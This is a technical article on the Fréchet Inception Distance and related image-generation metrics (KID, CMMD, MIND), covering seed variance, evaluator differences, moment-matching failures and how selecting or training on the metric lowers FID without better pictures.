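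The method used to resize images before training also affects FID. When the experimenters shrank the training photographs to 256 pixels and trained a new StyleGAN2 on each version, the model trained on nearest-pixel images reached an FID of 4.82, against 6.21 for PIL bicubic. The models were learning different distributions, and the jagged edges in the nearest-pixel images may have made them easier to imitate. The choice of resizing function can also change which checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) has the lowest FID.

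JPEG compression has an even larger effect. Real faces saved at quality 75, PIL's default, had an FID of about 21 against the same faces saved losslessly, although people can hardly see the difference. The FIDs of recent methods on this dataset typically differed by less than 1. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers changed FID by less than 0.01.

Compression can also improve a score. The photographs in a dataset of churches were JPEGs of quality 75, and a StyleGAN2 trained on them reproduced only some of the compression artefacts. Saving its output as JPEGs of quality 87 lowered the FID from 4.00 to 3.48, with no change to the generator. To prevent such accidents, the researchers released clean-fid, a library that resizes every image with an antialiased bicubic function and supplies matching reference statistics. They also recommend storing future training sets as PNGs, which are lossless.

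### Evaluation toolkits

Two programs can compute different FIDs from the same image files. Many ImageNet papers, such as *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025), use the evaluator released with the diffusion model ADM, along with its reference statistics. Others use torch-fidelity, which has a PyTorch copy of Inception-v3. *Energy-Guided Flow Matching* (2026) scored the same checkpoints of one model with both programs. Torch-fidelity's FIDs were always lower, by 0.02 to 0.06, but both programs showed the same progress over training. The difference doesn't matter when one program scores every model, but it can change which model appears better when papers that used different programs report close FIDs.

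A single paper may also need more than one set-up. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (Saied and Fleuret, 2026) uses the ADM network and statistics for ImageNet, but a different copy of Inception and another group's statistics for CIFAR-10.

*Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) uses the original authors' reference statistics where they released any, and otherwise computes them from the training images. These training sets range from 25,000 to 1,281,167 images. If we regard the reference images as a sample from a wider source, a set of 25,000 adds considerably more bias than one of over a million. Lee and Pak (2026) found in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* that the spread of the reference dataset also affects whether better samples lower the FID.

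The evaluator can't correct for how the researcher chose the class labels. A researcher generating 50,000 images across 1,000 ImageNet classes can make exactly 50 per class or draw the labels at random, in which case the count for a class typically differs from 50 by about 7. *Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself* (2025) notes that such small differences matter more as FIDs get lower, and that most generators in one family use the balanced counts.

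### Random seeds

A random seed fixes the sequence of random numbers a program uses. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured how much FID varies when only the seeds change. They trained several hundred SiT networks on 256×256-pixel ImageNet images, using about 100,000 GPU-hours. SiT is trained by flow matching, which means it takes mixtures of a training image and random noise and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the image.

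Their main experiment used 25 networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds. Each network generated ten sets of 50,000 images without guidance, using a different sampling seed for each set, which gave 250 FIDs in all. These ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. If two papers had reported those two numbers, readers would probably have credited the 2.10-point gap to a better method.

Most of the variation in FID came from training. The average FIDs of the 25 networks had a standard deviation of 0.44, about three times the standard deviation of 0.14 from repeatedly sampling one network. An error bar based on new samples from one network therefore leaves out the larger source of variation, however many samples the researcher draws.

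Dufour and colleagues then varied one source of randomness at a time and held the others fixed:

| What varied between training runs | Standard deviation of FID | Share of the full spread |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 | 100% |
| Noise added to the training images | 0.336 | 77% |
| Initial weights | 0.294 | 67% |
| Order of the training images | 0.221 | 51% |

The shares can add up to more than 100% because standard deviations don't add. If the three sources were independent, the squares of their standard deviations would add, and the total would be 0.50. The measured total was 0.44, so the sources partly overlap. Changing the order of the images usually made little difference, but it occasionally produced a bad run.

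Rounding differences between GPUs make two runs diverge even with identical seeds, but they changed FID little. The experimenters repeated one run 24 times with every seed fixed. The final weights differed by 5 to 6% of their size, but the standard deviation of FID was 0.047, less than resampling alone produces.

They also found no set of initial weights that was good in general. They combined ten initialisations with 15 choices of data order and noise, and the initialisation with the best average ranked first for only five of those 15 choices. Someone who tries ten initialisations and keeps the best has therefore mostly found a lucky combination of initialisation, data order and noise.

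Larger models and longer training did not remove the variation in FID between training seeds. Across four model sizes with 19 checkpoints each, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.74% to 2.06% of the average FID, with a median of 1.30%. For the largest model, the network from the best seed had the same FID after one million steps as the network from the worst seed had after two million. Researchers comparing two such runs could therefore report that training was twice as fast even though the method had not changed.

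### Tuning guidance for each seed

Dufour and colleagues also searched for the best guidance scale between 1 (no guidance) and 2 for each of the 250 combinations of training and sampling seed. Each search took about 14 FID calculations. The average FID fell from 34.7 to 7.4, and the spread between training seeds fell from 1.26% to 0.67% of the average.

But tuning the guidance scale also changed the order of the networks. Eight of the 25 moved at least five places, and the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.73, where 1 would mean no change. A researcher who picks the best network without guidance may therefore pick the wrong one for use with guidance. Resampling also matters relatively more after tuning, because retraining then moves FID only 1.87 times as much as resampling does. Comparisons also need equal tuning. If one paper searches for the best guidance scale and another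 uses a default, the search may account for the gap in FID.

### How large a gap is large enough

Dufour and colleagues advise treating any gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive. A larger gap can still easily be due to chance, because 1.3% is the standard deviation of one training run and a comparison involves two. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 1.8%. If the spread is Gaussian, two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than 1.3% almost half the time.

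Elsewhere, *The FID Lottery* suggests a threshold of about 2%, or 3 to 4% when comparing single training runs. The higher threshold fits the usual 95% standard, since 1.96 × 1.8% is about 3.6%. At an FID of 15, that is a gap of about 0.5. Averaging over several training runs divides the threshold by the square root of the number of runs, so four runs of each recipe would halve it.

These percentages come from one type of network, one training method and one dataset, and the spread from resampling, at least, varies between models. Chong and Forsyth found a standard deviation of 0.041 for StyleGAN at an FID of 4.33, or nearly 1%, compared with about 0.4% in the SiT experiment. Saied and Fleuret drew two independent sets of 50,000 images from one SiT model with identical settings and got FIDs of 12.5 and 12.7, a gap of about 1.6%.

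When two settings use the same trained network, pairing their images can remove much of the resampling noise. Saied and Fleuret generate each pair, one image per setting, from the same starting noise and class label, so chance differences in the starting points largely cancel. Pairing can't remove the variation from retraining the network.

### An example: 2.10 and 2.08

Suppose two papers report FIDs of 2.10 and 2.08 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, each for one trained network and one set of 50,000 images. The gap is 0.02, or about 1%. Judging whether the second model is better requires several facts besides the two FIDs.

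If the first paper used the ADM evaluator and the second used torch-fidelity, the difference in software could explain the whole gap. *Energy-Guided Flow Matching* found an offset of 0.02 to 0.06 between the two evaluators. With that offset, the first model would score between 2.04 and 2.08 on torch-fidelity, which equals or beats the second model's score. We would also need to know that both papers used the same reference statistics, resizing function, file format and method of choosing labels.

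Bias can also differ between models. At 50,000 images, two models whose slopes K differ by 1,000 have biases that differ by 0.02. The CIFAR-10 baselines above correspond to a K of nearly 50,000 for both sets together, so a difference of 1,000 would not be surprising. Only the extrapolated scores would show whether the models still rank in the same order.

The remaining work depends on whether we want to rank the two networks or the two recipes. To rank the networks, we can download both, generate new images and score them with one program. If the resampling spread is 0.4%, or about 0.008 at this FID, two sets of images per network would probably be enough. If it is 0.04, as for StyleGAN, we would need about 30 sets per network. We can find out which spread applies by repeating the measurement a few times.

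The papers don't support ranking the two recipes without retraining them. A spread of 1.3% between training seeds is about 0.027 here, so two runs of the same recipe could easily differ by 0.02. If the averages stayed at 2.10 and 2.08, the gap would reach the 95% standard after about 15 training runs of each recipe, or about four with the 0.67% spread found after tuning guidance. Both estimates assume that the percentages hold at an FID near 2, well below any average in the SiT experiments.

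### What an FID report must state

*No Channels Left Behind* (2026) gives an unusually complete description of its main FID protocol. It names the evaluator, the reference statistics, the number of images, the version of the weights, the decoder that turns the network's output into pixels, the guidance scale, the sampling seed and the error tolerances of the sampler. A reader could repeat the evaluation from this description, though one sampling seed gives no idea of the spread. A full report should state:

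- the number of generated images, the number of reference images, and whether the score is raw or extrapolated;
- the dataset, split, resolution and cropping behind the reference statistics, with the file itself or the code that rebuilds it;
- the evaluation program, its version and its copy of Inception-v3;
- the resizing function and file format for both sets, including any JPEG quality setting;
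- the checkpoint and the reason for choosing it, as when *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* discloses that it reports one model at 480,000 steps because the FID was slightly lower than at 500,000;
- the sampler, its number of steps or tolerances, the way of choosing class labels, and the guidance scale with the search that produced it;
- the number of training runs and of sampling seeds per run, with the average and standard deviation for each and not just the best score;
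- the real-to-real baseline for the same program and sample sizes.

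## Different image sets with the same means and covariances

A generator can have an FID of zero without matching the reference set, even with unlimited images and faultless software. The formula uses only means and covariances, so FID is zero whenever these agree, regardless of any other differences between the images.

### A worked example

Suppose that one feature measures brightness, with 0 for a medium picture, and that we have eight images of each kind:

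| Set | Brightness of the eight images |
|---|---|
| Real | −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 |
| Generated | −1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Both sets have mean 0. The squares add up to 8 in both, so both variances are 1. The FID is therefore 0, even though the two sets have no values in common. Six of the eight photographs have medium brightness, while every generated picture is rather dark or rather bright.

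Smooth distributions can also differ while having the same mean and variance. One example is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −0.96 and 0.96, each with a standard deviation of 0.28. The mixture also has mean 0, and its variance is the variance within each Gaussian plus the squared distance from its centre to 0, or 0.28² + 0.96² = 1. The FID is again 0, though about 20% of the single Gaussian lies within 0.25 of zero and only 0.6% of the mixture does.

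Chen proves that for every reference distribution with any spread, at least one different distribution has the same mean and covariance. If the reference isn't Gaussian, the Gaussian with that mean and covariance is an example. If it is Gaussian, we can construct one by replacing its value along each independent direction with a value equally likely to be one standard deviation above or below the mean.

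A set with the same mean and covariance as the reference set can also contain very few distinct points. Berthet and colleagues start from the reference mean and take a step of fixed length forwards and backwards along each independent direction, choosing directions with more variance more often. With 2,048 features, this gives 4,096 points whose mean and covariance exactly match the reference. In principle, a generator limited to 4,096 different embeddings could have an FID of zero against the whole of ImageNet, though there may be no images with exactly those embeddings.

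Inception features aren't always Gaussian, so two image sets can have the same feature means and covariances but different feature distributions. If both distributions were Gaussian, they would be identical. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues point out in *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) that the features are never negative and that about 2% of them are typically exactly zero. In *Rethinking FID* (2024), Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues applied three standard normality tests to the features of 30,000 COCO photographs, and all three rejected a Gaussian with p-values of virtually zero. But with that many images, even a slight departure from a Gaussian would give a tiny p-value, so the tests don't show how large FID's errors are in practice.

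### Noise images that score better than photographs

Chen illustrated the argument with 512 images of random noise, each 64 pixels wide, changing their pixels by gradient descent until their Inception mean and covariance came close to those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The procedure did not optimize for recognizable content, and the images still looked like noise at the end. Their FID was 24.7, while a separate set of 512 real photographs scored 58.6 against the same reference. When Chen repeated the test on CIFAR-10, the noise scored 31.1 and the photographs 76.0.

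Essentially all of the held-out photographs' score of 58.6 is small-sample bias, since both they and the reference set are ordinary ImageNet photographs. The noise images avoided most of this bias because the optimisation fitted them to the reference sample itself, including its accidental features. Against a fresh set of 512 photographs, the noise would probably score about as badly as real images do, or somewhat worse. The experiment shows that a set of images can come close to the right mean and covariance without containing one recognisable object, but it doesn't show that noise would beat photographs in a normal evaluation with 50,000 images.

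With only 512 images, neither covariance matrix has full rank, which might explain the result. Chen therefore ran a second version with 2,500 embeddings per set, more than the 2,048 features. For this version, Chen constructed two-humped embeddings directly, without pictures, and adjusted them to have exactly the mean and covariance of the reference sample. Their FID was 0.003, compared with 19.5 for real embeddings, so the reversal also occurs with full-rank matrices.

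The made-up embeddings still had the advantage of being fitted to the reference sample. A third version removed it by drawing fresh samples from a fixed two-humped distribution whose mean and covariance matched those of CIFAR-10 features in general:

| Embeddings in each set | FID, real against real | FID, two-humped against real |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 24.3 | 24.5 |
| 25,000 | 1.99 | 2.00 |

This is the fairest of the three comparisons. The two-humped embeddings no longer score better than the real ones, but FID doesn't distinguish the two, and using more samples doesn't help.

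### Maximum mean discrepancy

One alternative, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the two sets of embeddings without first reducing each to a mean and a covariance. It averages a function over each set and finds the largest gap between the two averages that any function from a chosen family can produce. In the brightness example, a function that equals 1 near medium brightness and 0 elsewhere averages 0.75 on the photographs and 0 on the generated pictures, so it separates the sets easily.

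The family needs limits, since an unrestricted function could separate any two samples by picking out individual images. A kernel sets these limits. It is a formula k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two embeddings. Once we have chosen it, we don't need to search through functions, because the squared MMD depends on only three averages:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of real images and take the average.
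2. Do the same for every pair of generated images.
3. Do the same for every pair with one image from each set.
4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.

If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. For the brightness example, we can use the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2σ²), with its width σ set to 1. Two equal values have similarity 1, values 1 apart have similarity 0.61, and values 2 apart have 0.14. The averages are 0.645 for real pairs, 0.568 for generated pairs and 0.532 for mixed pairs, so

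MMD² = 0.645 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.532 ≈ 0.15

The FID for these sets was 0.

This calculation treats the eight values as the whole distribution. When the images are only a sample, steps 1 and 2 have to leave out the pairing of each image with itself, because that pair always has similarity 1 and would inflate the first two averages. Leaving out these pairs makes the estimate unbiased, so it can be slightly negative when the true value is near zero, even if the code is correct.

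### KID and its cubic kernel

Bińkowski and colleagues introduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which is the squared MMD between Inception features with the kernel

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³

where x·y is the sum of the products of matching features and d is the number of features, 2,048. This kernel has no width to tune. The usual procedure computes the score on small subsets and averages the results. Bińkowski and colleagues drew 1,000 images 100 times. On photographs of bedrooms, real test images had an FID of 2.49 and a KID of 0.000, while the KIDs of eight GANs ranged from 0.028 to 0.370.

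With one feature, we can work out exactly what KID compares. Multiplying out the kernel gives

(xy + 1)³ = 1 + 3xy + 3x²y² + x³y³

Since the two images in a pair are independent draws, the average of each product is the product of the averages. The three averages then combine into

KID = 3 (difference of means)² + 3 (difference of mean squares)² + (difference of mean cubes)²

The last term lets KID detect differences that FID misses. Suppose that half of the real images have brightness −1 and half have 1, while 80% of the generated images have −0.5 and 20% have 2. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, so the FID is 0. But the means of the cubed brightnesses are 0 and 1.5, so the KID is 1.5² = 2.25.

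KID has the same flaw as FID, except that it also compares third moments. In the first brightness example, the cubes also average zero in both sets, so the KID is 0 even though the sets share no values. With many features, the kernel compares only the averages of products of up to three features. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which uses KID on predicted microscope images, accordingly warns that a low KID does not necessarily mean the predictions cover the whole experimental distribution.

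KID also failed to detect Chen's noise images. Their KID was −0.00005 and the held-out photographs' was 0.00001, both effectively zero. KID can also miss a simple loss of diversity when samples are small. With 100 embeddings of 100 features, Chen shrank one set towards its mean by between 5% and 25%, and a test based on KID detected the change in fewer than a quarter of trials.

### CMMD

The Gaussian kernel's expansion contains every power of the features, so it captures moments beyond the third, and the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, as *M3-Score* (2026) notes in its method for radiology images. To demonstrate this, Jayasumana and colleagues moved four overlapping Gaussians apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance from the starting distribution stayed at 0.0, while the MMD rose from 0 to 244.9 on their scale.

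CMMD, the proposed replacement for FID, changes both the features and the distance. Its features come from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, while Inception-v3 was trained on about a million labelled images. The score is the squared MMD, computed with a Gaussian kernel (σ = 10) and multiplied by 1,000.

Jayasumana and colleagues tested it on Muse, a text-to-image model that refines each picture in several rounds. They compared the full model with a version that stopped early. Three raters judged each pair of pictures, for 1,633 prompts:

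| Measure | Full model | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Lower is better for all three scores, so the pictures that people liked less scored better on both FID and KID. In another test, the experimenters encoded Muse's pictures as grids of codes, replaced a growing share of the codes at random and decoded the result. With 20% replaced, the damage was obvious, yet FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190 and continued to worsen as the damage increased.

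CMMD changes both the features and the distance, so these results don't show that the Gaussian summary caused the wrong ranking. KID makes no Gaussian assumption and still ranked the two versions of Muse in the wrong order, which suggests that the Inception features, or the choice of COCO photographs as the reference, mattered more in this case. The raters judged single pictures, so their preferences reflect realism but not diversity.

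The MMD also depends on the kernel's width, σ. In the brightness example, raising σ from 1 to 10 reduces the squared MMD from 0.15 to about 0.00000002. The brightness values are then so close together relative to σ that the kernel is nearly the same for every pair, and the higher moments contribute almost nothing. The MMD is still zero only for identical distributions, but no realistic sample would reveal so small a difference. Jayasumana and colleagues fixed σ at 10 after finding that it didn't much affect the overall trends in their experiments. *M3-Score* instead averages over several widths, which it sets from the typical distance between embeddings.

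### MIND

The Monge Inception Distance (MIND) goes back to the transport problem behind FID. Finding the cheapest pairing of two sets of points is slow in 2,048 dimensions but easy in one, where it is enough to sort both sets and pair them in order. Berthet and colleagues use this as follows:

1. Choose a random direction in feature space.
2. Project every embedding onto it, which leaves one number per image.
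3. Sort the real numbers and the generated numbers, and pair smallest with smallest, second smallest with second smallest, and so on.
4. Average the squared differences within the pairs.
5. Repeat for up to 1,000 directions, average the results, and multiply by three times the number of features.

The multiplication only brings the scores to about the same size as FIDs. The brightness example has just one direction. Sorting both sets pairs −2 with −1, three of the zeros with −1, the other three with 1, and 2 with 1. The values in each pair differ by 1, so the transport cost is 1 and MIND is 3. The average of this cost over all possible directions is zero only for identical distributions.

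MIND's main practical benefit is that it needs fewer images than FID. In tests on small ImageNet pictures, it could separate a diffusion model's images from real ones with 5,000 samples, while FID needed more than 10,000. Berthet and colleagues recommend 5,000 images where FID would use 50,000. At that size, computing the score is also over 100 times faster than computing FID. However, MIND is biased because it averages squares, so two finite sets of real images will still have a positive score.

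The same paper also tested a "sliced FID", which compares only means and standard deviations along each random direction. It put five training checkpoints in the right order about as well as MIND and MMD did. All three scores avoid estimating a full covariance matrix, which is hard to do. MIND and MMD may need fewer images for that reason, rather than because they drop the Gaussian summary.

Berthet and colleagues also attacked the scores with 4,096 copies of a single image. They altered the pixels imperceptibly to push the embeddings towards a set of points with the reference mean and covariance. The images still all looked the same, which is the most extreme form of mode collapse, but FID fell to 11.2% of its original value, MMD with a Gaussian kernel to 12.2% and MIND to 31.1%. A better distance such as MIND gives only limited protection when invisible changes to an image can move its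 embedding so far.

### How much this matters for ordinary generators

FID's defenders can reply that ordinary generators are not built to match only the mean and covariance. A generator that leaves out some kinds of image will normally change one or the other. Chen's own experiments support this. When Chen removed two of the ten classes from CIFAR-10 and compared 200 embeddings with 200 from the full set, a test based on FID detected the loss in 93% of trials, against 88% for KID and 83% for MIND. With half of the 200 classes missing from Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 94% for FID, 82% for KID and 65% for MIND.

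Rankings of trained models support the same conclusion. FID and KID ranked the eight bedroom GANs in the same order. In the largest comparison, *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) evaluated 41 generators on four datasets with several feature networks. With each network, the Fréchet distance and the kernel distance ranked the models almost identically. Changing the network affected the rankings much more than changing the distance. Stein and colleagues concluded that the Fréchet distance works well with a suitable network, but they did not consider Inception-v3 suitable. However, they used KID's cubic kernel, so both distances would miss differences beyond the third moment, and their agreement can't rule such differences out.

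The defence is weaker for generators that researchers have tuned to lower their FID. Lee and Kim note that researchers use the score to choose architectures, sampling methods and settings, and that they accept a new sampling method once it matches or lowers the FID. To some degree, this favours generators whose means and covariances are close to those of the real images, even when nobody is trying to cheat. Researchers have trained some recent generators on the Fréchet distance directly, and the defence no longer applies to those.

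A generator can also match the moments by memorising photographs. *The Fault in Our Metrics* scored random subsets of ImageNet against the full training set and got FIDs of 4.13 for 10,000 photographs, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. The scores fall almost exactly in proportion to 1/N, so they mostly reflect sample size. But a generator that had memorised those 50,000 photographs, under 4% of the training set, and returned each one once would also score 0.85. Because the photographs are a fair sample of ImageNet, the low score would be a correct measure of their realism and diversity, but readers couldn't tell from it that the generator had produced nothing new.

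The other argument for FID is that it allows comparison with nearly a decade of published results. This is a good reason to keep reporting it alongside other metrics, provided that the evaluator, reference statistics and number of images match those of the older papers. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), for example, reports both CMMD and FID for a faster sampling method. KID would be a less useful addition than CMMD, since it uses the same Inception features as FID and adds only the third moment.

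## What the Inception features see, and what happens when models are trained on FID

FID can't detect a fault that leaves a picture's Inception features unchanged, and neither can any other distance on the same features. Inception-v3's training favoured features that separate the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Suppose a much smaller classifier had one feature and only had to distinguish dogs from trucks. A feature that responds to fur would be enough. If a generator produced dogs with normal fur but three eyes, its FID on that feature could be 0.

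Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* that recognition training also makes features insensitive to texture and sharpness, which people notice. For example, a classifier should label a dog the same way whether the image is sharp or blurred. Their claim is only partly true of Inception-v3, whose features react strongly to JPEG compression that people can hardly see.

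### Seat belts in a collection of faces

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) mapped which parts of a picture affect FID most. They computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more, and calculated how sensitive FID was to each region of the added image.

ImageNet has no class for people or faces. On images generated by a StyleGAN2 trained on the FFHQ face photographs, FID was most sensitive to regions outside the face. These regions matched the class to which Inception-v3 gave the highest probability, such as seat belt or bow tie. As a check, the experimenters added noise to the more sensitive half of the pixels, which raised FID more than adding it to the other half. With pictures of cats, which have several ImageNet classes, the sensitive regions were mostly on the animal, though some were on background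 objects such as washbasins.

### Lowering FID by selecting pictures

A generator might therefore lower its FID by matching how often Inception-v3 recognises seat belts and bow ties in real images, without producing better faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this by selecting from images that StyleGAN2 had already generated. They counted how many of 50,000 real images had each ImageNet class as their most probable class, then kept generated images until the counts matched. This lowered FID by 8 to 11% on five datasets.

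They then matched all the features at once:

1. Generate 250,000 images, five times as many as the evaluation needs.
2. Give each image a weight, and adjust the weights until the weighted mean and covariance give the lowest FID.
3. Draw 50,000 images at random, using the weights as probabilities.

The generator stays the same throughout. The experimenters also computed the Fréchet distance (FD) on features from other networks to see whether the selected pictures were better. Of these networks, ResNet-50 is another ImageNet classifier, SwAV learned from images without class labels, and CLIP learned to match images with captions.

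| Features | Faces, random selection | Faces, weighted selection | Scenes, random selection | Scenes, weighted selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 5.30 | 1.78 (−66.4%) | 12.96 | 3.59 (−72.3%) |
| ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 3.85 (−37.0%) | 15.20 | 9.35 (−38.5%) |
| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.24 (−12.7%) | 3.12 | 2.60 (−16.7%) |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.64 (−4.3%) | 16.35 | 14.54 (−11.1%) |

The selected faces looked much like the random ones, even though FID had dropped by two-thirds, which researchers would normally treat as a breakthrough. Pictures with large weights had visible faults about as often as pictures with small weights. The small drop in the distance computed on CLIP features may reflect a slight real improvement. In another comparison, where the difference in quality was visible, the CLIP distance changed by about 40%, which is evidence against the objection that CLIP distances simply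 change less than FID does.

Using a different distance on the same features didn't help. On the faces, the same selection lowered KID by 87.5% and the MMD with a Gaussian kernel by 88.1%, even though the latter takes every moment into account.

The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN's discriminator uses a network trained on ImageNet classes, so information about those classes can leak into the generator. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with a StyleGAN2 that had similar FID and diversity. Projected FastGAN produced more distorted faces, and its FD on CLIP features was clearly worse.

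They still consider FID useful for detecting failed training, following the progress of one run and tuning settings. They advise more caution when comparing different architectures or training methods, because one may happen to reproduce the ImageNet objects better.

### Human raters and diffusion models

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues judged quality mainly by inspecting pictures. Stein and colleagues had more than 1,000 paid participants judge images from their 41 generators, and collected 207,000 responses. Each trial showed one image, either generated or from the training set, and the participant said whether it was real or fake. The researchers considered a generator more realistic when participants answered wrongly more often.

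Diffusion models fooled people more often than other models did on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedroom images, and about as often as GANs on faces. Yet GANs often had lower FIDs. Outside CIFAR-10, the experimenters found no strong correlation between how often a model fooled people and any common score computed from Inception features.

The participants saw one image at a time, so they could judge realism but not diversity. FID responds to both, so it might have favoured GANs for being more diverse. To test this, Stein and colleagues measured the diversity of images within each ImageNet class. GigaGAN had a better FID than most of the diffusion models, although its diversity was much further from that of real photographs, so diversity doesn't explain the disagreement between FID and the participants. About 13 people judged each real photograph, and they were no more likely to mistake rare ones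 for fakes.

Stein and colleagues recommend using DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of unlabelled images, instead of Inception. The FD on its features matched human judgements much better. In heatmaps like those of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, DINOv2 usually responded to the structure of the whole picture as well as to the main objects. A newer classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet with more classes still responded mostly to single objects. The FD on features from SwAV and the small version of CLIP used in the selection experiment matched human judgements poorly, so these networks are weak checks on the selected pictures. A larger version of CLIP did much better.

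However, the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features gives more weight to realism than to diversity. One model scored well even though its pictures within each class looked very similar. The human experiment measured only realism, so it couldn't correct for this.

### Using the Fréchet distance as a training loss

In April 2026, Yang and colleagues trained generators to minimise the Fréchet distance directly. If a low FID guaranteed good pictures, these generators should produce the best ones.

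Every term of the formula has a gradient, so in principle a generator can learn from it directly. But a reliable estimate takes about 50,000 images, and a training step normally handles at most about 1,000. Yang and colleagues solved this by using many images to compute the statistics and only the newest ones to compute the gradient:

1. The generator makes a batch of 1,024 images.
2. A fixed network such as Inception-v3 embeds them.
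3. The program adds the new embeddings to a queue of about 50,000 recent ones and removes the oldest.
4. It computes the mean and covariance of the queue, and the FD from the training photographs.
5. It adjusts the generator to lower that FD, treating all the older embeddings as constants.

The method fine-tunes a generator that already works, using only the mean and covariance of the real features. It never compares a generated picture with a particular photograph.

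With one feature, we can calculate the direction in which a training step pushes each picture. Let the real features have mean a and standard deviation σ, and let the N features in the queue have mean b and standard deviation τ. For a new image with feature x, the gradient of the FD is

(2/N) × (x − [a + (σ/τ)(x − b)])

The expression in square brackets is the point to which the optimal transport map from the generated Gaussian to the real one sends x, so training pushes each image towards that point. Suppose the real features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generator is too narrow, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Training then pushes an image at 0.3 towards 0.6 and one at −0.3 towards −0.6, which makes the images more varied. Once the means and standard deviations match, the gradient is zero for every image, even if the images still have faults.

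Yang and colleagues varied the size of the embedding queue for a small ImageNet generator that started with an FID of 3.31. Using only the current batch worsened the FID to 3.84. A queue of 5,000 lowered it to 1.05, and a queue of 50,000 lowered it to 0.89. A queue of 500,000 gave 1.22, because many of its embeddings came from an outdated version of the generator.

A variant without a queue keeps running averages, updating each one at every step to 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the new batch's value. It reached an FID of 0.81, and larger generators trained for longer reached 0.72. Each of these generators makes a picture in a single pass through the network.

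### Better than real photographs, according to FID

The 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, which are not in the training set, have an FID of 1.68 against the training photographs, so the generator that scored 0.72 has a better FID than real photographs.

*The Fault in Our Metrics* found an FID of 0.85 for 50,000 random training photographs, so perhaps half of the 1.68 comes from small-sample bias and the rest from differences between the two sets of photographs. But 0.72 is lower than even 0.85. The two papers may have used different software, and Yang and colleagues generated exactly 50 images per class, which removes some chance variation. A slight loss of variety can also reduce the bias, as Chen's experiment with shrunken embeddings showed. All of these could lower the FID without the generated pictures looking better than photographs.

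Yang and colleagues also deliberately pushed the Inception-based scores to extremes. They used a learning rate 100 times the usual one and trained the small generator to raise its Inception Score as well. Its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09 and its Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for the validation photographs, but its pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours.

### Averaging over six networks

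To avoid depending on Inception-v3 alone, Yang and colleagues computed the FD on six networks' features. The raw values differ enormously in scale. For the validation photographs, the FD is 56.87 on the features of ConvNeXt-v2, a newer image classifier, but only 0.04 on those of MAE, a network that learned to fill in hidden parts of images. They therefore divided each distance by the one for real photographs:

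ratio = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training)

The six-feature ratio is the average over Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP2. The last two learned from images with captions. Lower ratios are better, and validation photographs score exactly 1.

The next table compares copies of the same small generator that Yang and colleagues trained on different features. They trained none of them on CLIP features, so the last column is an independent check.

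| Features used as the training loss | FID | Six-feature ratio | Ratio on CLIP features alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.64 | 8.46 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |
| *Validation photographs* | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

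Among the copies trained on a single network, the ranking by CLIP is the exact reverse of the ranking by FID. Yang and colleagues compared sample pictures and found that the copy trained on Inception-v3 did not produce the best ones, despite its FID of 0.81. Copies trained on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 produced better-formed objects, though all three had worse FIDs than the starting point. The researchers judged the pictures by eye, but the CLIP ratios support their judgement.

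The two scores can move in opposite directions. Another generator, JiT-B, normally builds a picture in many steps and had an FID of 3.71 and a six-feature ratio of 15.65. After it was trained on Inception-v3 features to work in one step, its FID improved almost fivefold to 0.76, but its ratio, which averages over six networks, worsened to 22.48.

The best six-feature ratio at 256 by 256 pixels was 1.89. It belongs to a large generator trained on SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE together, whose FID was 0.77. (A copy of the same generator trained on Inception-v3 alone had the lower FID of 0.72, but a ratio of 4.86.) The 1.89 is an average of very different values:

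| Network | Ratio |
|---|---|
| MAE | 0.35 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.46 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 0.57 |
| DINOv2 | 1.74 |
| SigLIP2 | 2.46 |
| CLIP | 5.77 |

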